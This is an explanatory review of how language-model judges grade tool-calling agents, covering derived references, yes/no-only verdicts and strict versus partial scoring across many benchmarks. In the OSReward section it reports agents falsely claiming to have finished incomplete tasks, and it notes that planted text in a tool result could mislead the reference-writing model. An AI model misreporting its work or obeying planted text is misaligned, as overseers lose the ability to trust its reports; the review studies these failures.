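On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3-8B accepts 80% of correct argument values only if the threshold is as low as 0.002, a score at which "No" is about 500 times as likely as "Yes". A plain yes/no answer has its threshold near 0.5, so it would reject at least 20% of the correct values, and probably many more. Even at 0.002, Qwen3-8B accepted at most about 25% of history-only values, so at 0.5 it would reject at least three quarters of them.

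On FC-RewardBench, the same model's threshold rounds to 1.0000, so a plain yes/no answer would accept more than 80% of the correct values. A developer who found that Qwen3-8B rarely rejects correct values in single requests would be badly wrong to expect the same in multi-step tasks.

The derivation gap therefore differs from the share of correct values that a yes/no judge would reject. In one FC-RewardBench case, Jev gave a correct default a score of 0.73. That score is below Jev's threshold of 0.86, so the case counts towards the gap, but a plain yes/no answer would have been "yes".

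A developer who can see the judge's scores can use labelled examples to choose a better threshold. This helps only if the judge usually scores correct values above wrong ones. Ma and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 100, and guessing gives 50. Qwen3-8B has 66.79 on ComplexFuncBench as a whole but 49.18 on history-only values, so no threshold would make it useful for those values.

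### Hiding the source of the right value

Ma and colleagues ran several controlled tests, mostly with CLM, Jev, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, to find out why judges reject correct values. In the first test, they took 257 cases from FC-RewardBench and moved one correct value in each from the request to the result of an earlier call. That result lists eight saved items, and the rewritten request identifies the right one by an attribute that no other item has. In one version, the right item is second in the list, where the judge can see it. In the other, it is last, and the judge can't see it because the list is cut off before that point. A wrong item is first in both versions.

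AUROC was between 91.89 and 99.88 when the correct item was visible and between 39.80 and 49.03 when it was hidden. When the hidden correct item was compared only with the visible wrong value, AUROC was between 26.71 and 39.88, so the wrong value ranked higher in about 60% to 73% of comparisons.

The judges preferred the value they could see, although a careful reader could have noticed that the item at the top didn't match the user's description. If they had merely lacked information, they should have been unsure about both values. When three of the judges also received the full list, their AUROC returned to at least 98.39.

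### Restoring the full history

The full history also helped on ComplexFuncBench, but only with values that the cut had removed. It narrowed the gap on history-only values by between 37.50 and 62.84 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the remaining gap of 3.36 points is within the margin of error.

The full history did not improve AUROC on values with no source for any of the three judges that received it, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's by 13.83 points. It made the input longer but still did not state the right value. Qwen3-8B's overall AUROC on ComplexFuncBench barely changed, from 66.79 to 66.92.

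### Defaults in plain sight

The function description in the prompt states the default values, so missing text can't explain why judges reject them. In one case, a user asks for details of someone's internships without naming an organisation. The function's parameter for the organisation's name defaults to "Not specified". That value is correct, but CLM, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B all scored it below 0.5.

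Ma and colleagues first added a line that repeated the default and listed which related words appeared in the request. This changed the share of correct defaults that the judges accepted by at most 6.18 points. They then added a short explanation, written by another model, that the user had named no organisation and so the parameter should take its default. With these explanations, acceptance rose to between 73.02% and 88.06%.

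These figures cover 142 defaults for which the added text included a statement that the default applied, so the selection favours the text. But the result is similar for all 185 correct defaults, where acceptance rose from 50.54–65.95% to 73.35–86.20%. The judges evidently had the facts but didn't draw the conclusion without the added text.

A judge that rejects a default value may also penalise a difference that has no effect. Zhong and colleagues treat two calls as equivalent if they return the same result, so a hotel search for one adult matches a search that doesn't specify the number of adults, as long as the default is one.

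### Evidence that supports a wrong value

A judge that accepts values because they appear in its input will also accept wrong values that appear there. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong history-only values from ComplexFuncBench, searched the full history for each one, and added the surrounding text to the judge's input. Snippets found this way always contain the proposed value, whether or not it is right for the argument.

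The average score rose by 14.28 to 39.39 points on a 100-point scale. At a threshold of 0.5, CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B then accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2, so this larger model was much better at checking whether the snippet supported the value for that purpose.

The same habit causes both kinds of error. An agent that correctly relies on a default may get a false negative, while an agent that copies the ID of the wrong hotel may get a false positive. These errors can cancel out in a pass rate, but not for an agent that makes mostly one kind of choice. The errors also make it risky to give a judge more evidence by searching the log for the value under test.

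### Deriving a reference first

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called DEREF, for "derived reference". It has three steps:

1. A second model, the deriver, reads the full history and the function description, but not the proposed value.
2. For each argument, it writes up to three sentences that give the expected value and its source, or say that the context doesn't determine it.
3. The judge reads these sentences along with its usual shortened input and scores the proposed value as before.

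This makes the validity check close to an equivalence check against a reference that a model writes for each check. The deriver is Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning on. In the Perth example, it found the vehicle ID in the search result, and Qwen3-8B's score for the ID rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

DEREF improved AUROC for all six judges that Ma and colleagues tried it with, on every benchmark.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | ComplexFuncBench | FinTrace |
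|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.51 → 89.59 | 63.41 → 85.55 | 83.36 → 89.10 |
| Jev | 90.83 → 93.30 | 75.01 → 88.73 | 89.11 → 93.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.79 → 89.48 | 66.79 → 83.13 | 85.15 → 92.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91.95 → 93.39 | 78.92 → 95.09 | 89.31 → 92.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.05 → 89.36 | 61.31 → 78.29 | 82.29 → 91.07 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.92 → 88.90 | 66.70 → 87.55 | 81.39 → 90.55 |

In the test with the hidden item, DEREF raised AUROC to at least 98.40 for all four judges.

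For the smaller judges, part of the gain comes from having a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, write the reference. When Qwen3.8-27B instead judged the values directly, with reasoning and the full history, it scored 90.27 on ComplexFuncBench, higher than any of the other five judges with DEREF. It scored 95.09 when it first wrote a reference without seeing the value and then judged without reasoning. Working out the answer before seeing the value seems to help even when the same model does both steps.

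RevisEval, an older method in which a model rewrites the proposed call and the judge receives the rewritten version, did nearly as well, trailing DEREF by an average of 1.46 to 2.38 points depending on the benchmark. A likely weakness of RevisEval is that its model is shown the proposed value and may leave a mistake in place. On ComplexFuncBench, it kept 17.02% of the wrong values, whereas DEREF's deriver, which wasn't shown them, produced the wrong value under test in 1.10% of cases.

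With DEREF, gaps of 26 to 38 points remained on history-only values, which is larger than with the full history alone. On FinTrace, only one of the four judges tested had a smaller gap with DEREF for values with no source, by 2.55 points.

Writing a reference is also slow compared with giving a one-word verdict. For ComplexFuncBench, the deriver took 7.27 seconds to write a reference, whereas Qwen3.8-27B took 0.12 seconds to judge a value with the reference in its input. The deriver writes a separate reference for each argument, and a correct call in this test has almost five arguments on average. Several proposed values for the same argument can share a reference, which helps when comparing agents on a fixed test set but not when checking a single live call. For a strong judge on single requests, the benefit may not justify the extra time, since Qwen3.8-27B gained only 1.44 points on FC-RewardBench.

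### When the derived reference is wrong

A judge that follows a derived reference will also follow its mistakes. Ma and colleagues measured this by changing only the correct value to a wrong one in references that named it. In one example, a user wants an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The altered reference gave the time as 15:00 but still quoted the user's words. All four judges accepted 15:00 and rejected the correct 17:00.

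That case is extreme, because all four judges reversed both verdicts for only 14 of the 749 arguments from FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench. But the average effect on these two benchmarks was large. At a threshold of 0.5, the judges' acceptance rates fell by 15.36 to 57.07 points for correct values and rose by 20.38 to 57.79 points for wrong ones. By contrast, when Verma and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did about as well with a wrong reference as with the right one. On FinTrace, the judges were harder to mislead into accepting wrong values, perhaps because rule-generated mistakes are easier to recognise.

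The deriver makes some mistakes even without tampering. On FC-RewardBench, it named the wrong value under test in 8.19% of cases, and with DEREF, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 13.00% of wrong values. Someone could also plant text in a tool result to mislead the deriver. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend human review, or a check that doesn't rely on the judge, for high-stakes calls.

The benchmarks may also make DEREF look more reliable than it would be in practice, because they accept only one value for each argument. In ComplexFuncBench, annotators deleted search results that would have made more than one value acceptable. A real hotel search may return several suitable rooms, and a judge that follows the reference would reject every room except the one the deriver named.

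## Judges that may answer only yes or no

With DEREF, a judge reads a written derivation before giving a verdict. SynAE's prompts give the judge no derivation and forbid it to write one. Three experiments measured the effect of such a ban, but all three tested judges on answers to questions rather than on tool calls. The closest case for tool calls is a benchmark that imposes the ban without testing its effect.

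### A judge of voice agents

*From Text to Voice* tests models that take spoken requests and call tools. Researchers at Dialpad, a business phone company, converted written test conversations into speech, so each spoken request has a written version with the same expected call. One of their two sources is Confetti, a benchmark of customer conversations, from which they kept the 313 items that require a tool call.

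Code compares the agent's calls with the expected ones. Because companies often have logs without expected calls, the researchers also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the responses without a reference. Each judge receives the conversation, the available tools and the agent's response. The response is correct if the agent chose the right tool, or if it made no call because no tool was relevant. The judge must answer only "1" or "0".

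| Voice model | Code | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 70% | 81% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 59% | 76% | 77% |

Both judges passed far more responses than the code did, partly because the prompt's two rules don't mention argument values. A hotel search in the wrong city satisfies both rules. When a model handled the written request correctly but failed on the spoken one, wrong values were the most common fault, accounting for 40% to 57% of these failures.

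The judges also disagreed about which model was best. The code scores Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live 10 points above Qwen3-Omni, GPT-5 scores it 2 points below, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores it 5 points above. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro favours models from its own family.

Two human experts reviewed 200 cases in which the judges disagreed, and preferred Gemini's verdict in 52% and GPT-5's in 48%. Since there are only two possible verdicts, each judge was wrong in about half of these cases. The experts didn't review cases in which both judges gave the same verdict, so the check can't show how often either judge agrees with people overall.

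The researchers also tried open Qwen3 models as judges. Those with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-5 and Gemini on more than 80% of verdicts, and the 32B model on more than 85%. But a judge that always answered "1" would have agreed with them almost as often as the 8B model, because GPT-5 and Gemini answered "1" for 76% of responses with a reference and 82% without one, averaged over the three voice models.

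These figures don't show how much the ban on explanations hurt the grading, because the judges never graded the same responses while giving explanations. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason in hidden text before they answer, and when they do, the ban removes only the visible reasoning.

### Dropping the explanation

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) uses judges that compare answers to factual questions with reference answers and reply "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. In one test, Badshah and Sajjad varied the instruction, asking GPT-3.5-turbo to judge answers by Mistral 7B by giving either only a verdict or its reasons first.

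Without explanations, 13% of the verdicts changed when the judge graded the same answers again, and Cohen's kappa with human annotators fell from 0.95 to 0.72. If 40% of the answers are correct, as people found for Mistral's answers to one question set, these kappas mean that the judge and the annotators agree on about 98% and 87% of answers, so banning explanations would add about 11 wrong verdicts per 100. In a separate test with explanations, the judge gave the same verdicts on 100 answers in all five runs.

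The size of the loss is doubtful, however. Badshah and Sajjad don't report how many answers they used to compare the two instructions. The starting kappa of 0.95 is also higher than in their main results, where the same judge, with explanations, scored between 0.725 and 0.902 on Mistral's answers to four question sets. The lowest of these scores is barely above the reduced kappa of 0.72.

It is also unclear why an explanation would help this judge. Badshah and Sajjad found no significant difference between asking for the reasons first and asking for the verdict first. An explanation that follows the verdict can't change it, so the benefit can't come only from working through the question in writing. Perhaps the request for an explanation itself changes the verdict, or the prompt that asked only for a verdict was worse in some other way.

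### Comparing similar answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether judges are consistent. Their test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, with the order swapped the second time, and may declare a tie. A pair counts as inconsistent if the swap changes the judge's preference. Six models of different ability wrote the answers in the easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question in the hard set, so those answers are closer in quality.

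The judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before the verdict. When Feng and colleagues allowed only the verdict, consistency generally fell on both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed stable or improved. Qwen3-30B had been inconsistent on 41% of the hard pairs with explanations, so a 52% increase would bring that rate to about 63%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models depend more on the explanation. But DeepSeek-V3 wasn't the better judge by their own measure, since it was inconsistent on 47% of the hard pairs even with explanations. It is a much larger model, using 37 billion parameters to compute each token compared with 3.3 billion for Qwen3-30B, and this difference may matter more than skill at judging.

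A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. If it called every pair a tie, it would be perfectly consistent but useless. Across 13 models, the less consistent ones made more errors on questions with known answers (a rank correlation of 0.89), but those judges were allowed to explain their answers. Without explanations, a model might look consistent only because it declares more ties.

### Ten tokens against 8,192

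In the largest of the three experiments, short verdicts often did better than long ones. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models judged solutions to mathematics, science and general questions from eight benchmarks, and they always had a reference. Each setting had 64,824 verdicts, and code determined which were right.

In the short setting, the judge had ten tokens for a one-word verdict, while in the long setting it had up to 8,192 tokens and reasoned step by step first. Three models always reason before they answer and would have used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict, so only 13 ran in both settings. The table shows the accuracy of six of those 13, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

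| Judge | Mathematics, 10 tokens | Mathematics, 8,192 | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 96% | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 94% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 83% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 94% | 59% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 94% | 75% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 67% | 47% | 63% |

On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges did better with ten tokens than with the long budget, and the five exceptions all have 3 billion parameters or fewer. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with the long budget. For Phi-4 and the two largest Qwen3 models, the budget changed accuracy on general questions by less than one point.

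Besides being short, the prompt had the advantage of limiting the judge to the final answer, which is all that the code checks. A judge that reads the working closely may reject a correct answer because of a faulty step, and the code then counts the rejection as an error. Long reasoning could also mislead a judge into accepting a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 96% to 86%, and Laddha and colleagues found that it tended to follow plausible steps in the solution to a wrong answer.

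Reasoning did help some judges on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71% to 95%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain to pronouns needing step-by-step analysis, but the judge already had the right answer and only needed to compare it with the solution. Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size, reached 94% with ten tokens.

With ten tokens, about 60% to 65% of the top three judges' errors were wrong solutions that they accepted. At an error rate of about 11%, this would make the judged pass rate 2 to 3 percentage points too high. Some of these errors may be the code's rather than the judges', because the code marks a solution as wrong whenever it can't extract an answer.

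### Strict and lenient judges

Laddha and colleagues also gave five of the judges different personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. The table shows accuracy over all eight benchmarks.

| Judge | Tokens | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 10 | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 8,192 | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
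| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,192 | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 10 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 8,192 | 87.2% | 87.3% | 85.9% |

With a ten-token output limit, the strict persona lowered no judge's score by more than 1.4 points. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 11.9 points and Llama's by 5.4. Laddha and colleagues attribute Phi-4-mini's drop to false negatives, because the model reasoned its way from correct verdicts to wrong ones. Ten tokens are too few for that kind of reasoning.

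The lenient persona had the opposite effect on Llama, which lost 10.2 points with ten tokens but only 2.4 with the long budget. Told to give partial credit and not to penalise minor errors, Llama began to accept wrong solutions with plausible working. A short verdict therefore made some judges less prone to excessive strictness but made Llama more prone to leniency. Phi-4 and the two Qwen3 models in this test changed by at most 2.2 points under either persona.

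SynAE's prompts combine a strict rule with a one-word verdict. If its judge behaved like Phi-4-mini, letting it reason at length under the same rule could make it reject more valid work. This is uncertain because SynAE's validity check gives the judge no reference to check unclear cases against.

### Before the first word

A language model computes each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. A verdict-only judge can't write down intermediate results, so it has to reach its verdict before it writes its first token. The layers can work on many parts of the input at once and pass intermediate results to later layers. But if the check requires a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one, the model may run out of layers before it finishes.

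A larger model can usually do more in a single pass. This would explain why DeepSeek-V3 worked without explanations in SAGE, and why Qwen3-8B did well on WinoGrande with ten tokens while Qwen3-4B did not.

Written steps help only if they are correct and cover the detail that matters. In CETBench, GPT-4o's reasoning often missed that detail. A judge that writes down a wrong step may also base later steps on it.

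### One argument or ten calls

None of these experiments varied the number of tool calls, so what follows is inferred from the mechanism. To check a single tool argument, a judge may only need to find the value in the request and compare the two. For a sequence of ten calls, it has to check each tool and its arguments, trace values to the calls that produced them, and make sure that no request was missed. It then has to combine the results into a single yes or no.

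Small error rates add up over a long sequence. Suppose a judge wrongly finds fault with a correct call with probability e, independently for each call, and rejects the sequence if it finds any fault. It then accepts a correct sequence of n calls with probability

TPR = (1 − e)ⁿ

If limiting the judge to yes or no raised e from 2% to 5%, the TPR would fall from 98% to 95% for one call, but from 82% to 60% for ten calls.

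A judge that can't check every call in one pass might go by its overall impression. Nine correct calls and one wrong one make a good impression, so this judge would tend towards false positives. The ban could therefore raise or lower the pass rate.

How the calls depend on one another should matter as well as their number. Ten separate weather lookups require no tracing, and the model can check them in parallel. The faulty near copy of the Portland plan has only eight calls, but the judge has to follow a chain in which each link depends on the previous one, from the filter's input to a fetched list, then to a cache key, and then to a search for the wrong city.

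One could test this by inserting the same kind of fault into plans of different lengths and having each judge grade them with and without written steps. The plans should include both chains of dependent calls and independent calls, to separate the effect of length from the effect of dependency.

### When an explanation matters most

The difference between SLMJURY and SAGE is probably due in large part to whether the judge had a reference answer. SLMJURY gave the judge the right answer, so it mainly had to compare the solution with that answer, and a good judge needed few intermediate steps. In SAGE, the judge had to develop its own standard and apply it to answers of similar quality. GPT-4o's results on ACPBench are consistent with this explanation, since its accuracy on planning questions fell sharply when it had to solve them without reasoning or examples.

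By this account, banning explanations should harm validity checks more than equivalence checks. Judge size matters too, because the smallest judges in SLMJURY gained from reasoning even with a reference. *DAFE* fits less well, since its judge had a reference and still appeared to lose a lot. It is weaker evidence than SLMJURY because it doesn't state its sample size and its starting kappa is inconsistent. AgentJudgeBench found almost no effect from switching reasoning off, but its judges still wrote short justifications.

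A missing reference can do far more damage than a missing explanation. With the reference, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 38% of Mistral's answers to one set of questions, close to the 40% that people found correct. When Badshah and Sajjad removed the reference, it accepted 83%, which must have included at least 72% of the wrong answers.

Restricting the judge to yes or no is most likely to hurt on tasks like SynAE's validity check, where a 7B model has to judge whole sequences of calls without a reference. The restriction should be safer for SynAE's comparison prompt, which includes a reference, when the calls are independent. But if calls depend on earlier results, the judge still has to trace those results through the chain.

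### Checking verdicts without reasons

Even if a ban on explanations left every verdict unchanged, it would make errors harder to find. In one Confetti item from *From Text to Voice*, a user asks for a hotel in Portland, and the agent asks for dates and preferences before searching. The expected response was an immediate search. Judging without a reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the agent's question and GPT-5 rejected it. A bare "0" doesn't show whether GPT-5 thought the agent should have searched at once, which would call for a clearer rule in the prompt, or misread the conversation, which would call for a better judge.

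A judge's explanation doesn't reliably show how it reached its verdict. In Badshah and Sajjad's repeated runs, GPT-3.5-turbo gave identical verdicts but often cited different facts to support them. Some explanations also contained made-up reasons. Mistral 7B rejected "Hermann Müller" as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, although the reference gave the same name, and its explanation named Gustav Stresemann as the signatory.

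But a false explanation can still reveal a wrong verdict. Comparing Mistral's explanation with the reference shows that the judge ignored the reference. In another case, the reference gave November 24, 2024 as the date of a football game, but a judge accepted January 1, 2023 and wrote that it matched the information provided. A reviewer can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about football.

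Verdict-only judges give reviewers fewer ways to look for the judge's errors. A reviewer can run the judge several times and inspect the items on which its verdict changes, or inspect those with a first-token score near the threshold. Neither method finds errors that the judge makes consistently and with high confidence.

A developer who wants a simple verdict and a record for review can ask for the verdict first and a short explanation after it. Code can read the first word, and a reviewer can read the rest when a verdict looks wrong. The explanation comes too late to help the judge decide, so this order suits tasks that need little reasoning. For a long chain of tool calls, it makes more sense to let the judge write out its reasoning first and end with the verdict in a fixed format.

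## Counting partial correctness as failure

SynAE's rule that partial correctness means "no" sets a stricter standard for the agent, which lowers the pass rate even if the judge makes no mistakes. Errors in applying the rule can also change the pass rate, since the judge may still accept half-finished work or begin to reject complete work.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing grading

Suppose a task has n required elements, such as calls or arguments, and an agent gets each one right with probability a, independently of the others. Then

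strict pass rate = aⁿ

average partial credit = a

The table compares the strict pass rates of two agents, one with a = 0.95 and one with a = 0.97.

| Required elements | a = 0.95 | a = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% |
| 20 | 36% | 54% |

Average partial credit stays at 95% for one agent and 97% for the other, however long the task is. Their strict pass rates fall as tasks get longer, and the gap between them grows from 2 points to more than 18. Strict grading therefore magnifies small differences in reliability. It also makes a dataset of longer tasks look harder, even if an agent handles each element as well as it does in shorter tasks.

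The average credit alone doesn't determine the strict pass rate, which also depends on how mistakes are spread across tasks. With ten elements per task and an average credit of 95%, the strict pass rate can range from 50%, if every failed task has one wrong element, to 95%, if every failed task has all ten wrong. Real mistakes often occur together in the same task, because an agent that misreads a request may get every later call wrong.

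### When the two scores rank agents differently

Suppose each task has four elements. One agent completes 60% of the tasks and gets nothing right in the rest, so its strict pass rate and average credit are both 60%. Another completes only 40% of the tasks but gets three of the four elements right in the rest, so its strict pass rate is 40% and its average credit is 85%.

*ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found such a reversal with real agents. It tested seven models on 362 tasks involving calendars, email, files and task lists, and used code to check the state each agent left behind. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict pass rate, 45.3%, with an average credit of 0.787. GPT-5.3-Codex came fourth on strict pass rate, with 40.6%, but first on average credit, with 0.824. If every passed task earned full credit, Opus earned about 61% of the credit on the tasks it failed, and Codex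 about 70%. Opus's lead over Codex in strict passes is only 17 tasks, so chance may explain some of it.

The strict score is suitable for deciding whether an agent can work without supervision. In one ClawForge task, the agent has to remove an outdated follow-up item for a product release, add the correct one and create a matching calendar event. An agent that adds the new item without removing the old one would earn partial credit, even though it leaves two conflicting instructions, which could be worse than doing nothing. The strict score also suits SynAE's validity check, because a synthetic record with even one wrong call is a faulty answer key.

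Partial credit is more useful during development, especially on tasks so hard that every agent's strict pass rate is close to zero. But a partial score depends on how the grader divides up the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, divides tasks into checkpoints and checkpoints into steps. If a task has a one-step checkpoint and a four-step checkpoint, and the agent gets only one of the five steps wrong, in the four-step checkpoint, the share of completed checkpoints is 0.5, but the average share of correct steps per checkpoint is 0.875. The strict score is 0 however the grader groups the steps.

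Some benchmarks combine strict and partial scoring. *Bank-World* (2026) gives partial credit for banking tasks but sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint, separates critical from non-critical criteria and caps the penalty for non-critical faults at 0.3. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports both a strict success rate and a partial score, which counts a requirement as failed if one of its prerequisites failed.

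### PluginEval: strict grades with a diagnosis

A strict grade can still show what went wrong. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese. In 2,500 of them, the agent has to call one or more tools, and it passes only if it calls every required tool and gets every argument right. In the other 500, it should not call a particular tool, or should call none.

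The judge, GPT-5.2, compares the agent's calls with verified reference calls. Tool names must match exactly. For each tool that appears in both lists, the judge decides whether the arguments mean the same thing and gives a yes/no verdict with a brief justification. It may use the request to interpret an argument but not to add requirements, and a call that merely looks plausible doesn't pass. The judge checks matching calls separately, and Xu and colleagues apply the all-or-nothing rule to the whole request, so the judge never has to decide whether partial success is good enough.

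Each failed request gets one error label. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Fully correct | Required tool missing | Wrong argument | Unwanted tool called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 34% | 17% | 33% |

The first three percentages are shares of the 2,500 requests that need a tool, and the last is a share of the other 500. GPT-5.4 trails Opus by 18 points because it more often fails to call a required tool, not because it gets arguments wrong. A pass rate alone would not show this. But a request with both a missing tool call and a wrong argument gets only one label, so GPT-5.4 may make more argument errors than the table shows.

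Xu and colleagues use "false positive" to mean an unwanted tool call by the agent, so their false positive rate doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 accepted invalid work.

In a separate check, three people reviewed 300 of the judge's labels and confirmed 95% to 99% of the passes and 88% to 93% of the wrong-argument labels. They also confirmed every label for a missing or unwanted tool, which is unsurprising because those labels depend only on tool names. If the same rates held for Opus, the judge would have wrongly passed about 1% to 3% of the requests that need a tool and wrongly failed about 1% to 2%, so the errors would largely cancel out in the pass rate.

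### Judges accept unfinished work

PluginEval's judge handles one call at a time, whereas SynAE's has to detect by itself that something is missing from a whole sequence. Judges often miss such omissions when they grade agents that operate a computer through its screen.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs of such agents. Three annotators labelled each run and senior reviewers settled disagreements, which gave 440 successes and 579 failures. Then 27 models judged the runs from the instruction, the last five screenshots and the agent's written thoughts and actions, giving a brief explanation before each verdict.

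In two thirds of the wrong verdicts, the judge accepted an incomplete task, and wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. The next table shows five of the judges. The last column is calculated from the identity for the judged pass rate. The true pass rate is 43%.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | 42% |
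| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 74% |

Sun and colleagues write that accepting incomplete tasks was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose rates work out to about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections. Perhaps the claim covers only the seven judges whose errors they plot. Most of the 27 judges were clearly lenient, but a few were strict.

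Sun and colleagues asked the judges whether the agent had "reasonably completed" the task, which allows for small omissions. Their prompt had no rule like SynAE's, so the experiment doesn't test whether judges follow one. They suggest that an explicit instruction to verify completion might help, but they didn't try one.

Telling the judge to count partial correctness as failure would help only when the judge detects that a task is incomplete but would otherwise pass it. In the typical wrong acceptance of an incomplete task, the judge accepted the agent's false claim to have finished, even though the prompt included a warning that the history may contain such claims. A judge that mistakes an incomplete task for a complete one will also answer "yes" under SynAE's rule.

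Sun and colleagues attribute the judges' leniency to their reliance on the agent's own account. When they removed the agent's thoughts and actions from the input, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5% to 7% when they changed the screenshots. But accuracy also fell by 7.2 points, so on balance the text helped the judges. SynAE's check of final outputs is vulnerable to the same problem, since the output is the agent's own report.

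### Strict wording changes verdicts

Judges respond when a prompt sets a stricter threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether agents had behaved safely under a strict policy and a lenient one, both covering the same six kinds of harm. For example, under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user authorised that exact recipient, and doubtful cases count as unsafe. Under the lenient policy, sharing is unsafe if the agent had clear evidence that the user hadn't authorised it or if it causes significant harm, and borderline cases lean towards safe.

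Each judge graded 200 runs under both policies. Switching from strict to lenient changed 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, 61.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's, 35% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. It also changed 59% of the verdicts from a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. As expected, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe.

A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many or too few. The runs came from a benchmark with both strict and lenient human labels, and Weng and colleagues had sampled it so that the two labels differed in half the cases. If the 200 runs kept that balance, people would have changed about half of their verdicts, more than Haiku and fewer than DeepSeek.

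Changing the tone had much less effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced phrases such as "must not" with "should avoid" in another policy, at most 6.1% of a judge's verdicts changed beyond its normal variation between identical runs. The large shifts therefore probably came from the explicit thresholds and the instruction for doubtful cases. SynAE's rule is emphatic, but it has neither an explicit threshold to define "partial" nor an instruction for doubtful cases.

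Rewording a policy can also change a judge's verdicts when the meaning stays the same. Moving an exception to the start of the policy changed up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts beyond normal variation, although three annotators had agreed that the two versions were equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no change beyond normal variation. A developer who rewrites a rule about partial correctness should therefore measure the judge's error rates again, even if the meaning seems unchanged.

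### Stricter prompts trade one error for another

A stricter prompt can reduce false positives while increasing false negatives. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 judges, combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded the same 600 responses to very hard questions and saw the correct answer to each question.

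The base prompt gave only a minimal instruction. The long prompt added 14 worked examples and several principles, including that any wrong or missing part makes the whole answer false. It also had an instruction for the judge to think carefully but output only the verdict. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. The last two columns are calculated from the published error counts and shares.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of errors that are false positives | False positives | False negatives |
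|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt prevented 81 false positives but added 150 false negatives. This made the judges slightly less accurate but the judged pass rate more accurate. The pass rate was about 2.1 points too high with the base prompt and only 0.2 points too high with the long one, where false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out.

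Results differed widely between the models behind this average. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, false negatives rose from 4 to 54 in 1,200 verdicts, while false positives rose from 19 to 22. GPT-5.6 Terra had 22 false positives with either prompt, but its false negatives rose from 9 to 56. For these two models, the stricter prompt rejected more good answers without catching more bad ones. gpt-oss-120b caught more bad answers, with false positives falling from 16 to 4, but its false negatives rose from 9 to 25. Laddha and colleagues similarly found that a strict persona made some judges less accurate when they had room to reason.

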